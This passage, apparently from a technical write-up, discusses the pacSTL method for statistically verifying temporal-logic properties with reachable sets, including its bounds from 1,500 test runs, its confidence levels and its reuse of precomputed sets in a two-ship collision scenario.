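Both ranges are positive, so both methods prove that the property usually holds. The reachable sets give a weaker bound because a run can leave its set at some step and still satisfy the formula. By the same inequality as before, 2.2% corresponds to 5 of the 1,500 test runs falling outside the range, and 9.1% to about 75 runs leaving the reachable sets.

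The time for the reachable sets excludes building them, while most of the 6.6 seconds was used to generate runs. *pacSTL* has the advantage when the formula changes, because it can reuse the same sets without any new runs, for example if the minimum height rises to 0.95 metres. In a second test, with two ships on a collision course, it rotated and shifted precomputed sets to match the other ship's current position and direction.

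Part of the looseness comes from the extremely high confidence level. Even with no failures in 1,500 runs, the limit would be 1.4% at β = 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.2% at 95% confidence. The researchers did not compare their method with conformal ones because existing conformal methods for reachable sets generally guarantee only average coverage. Lin and Bansal's inequality would supply the missing confidence level, so the methods could be compared on equal terms.
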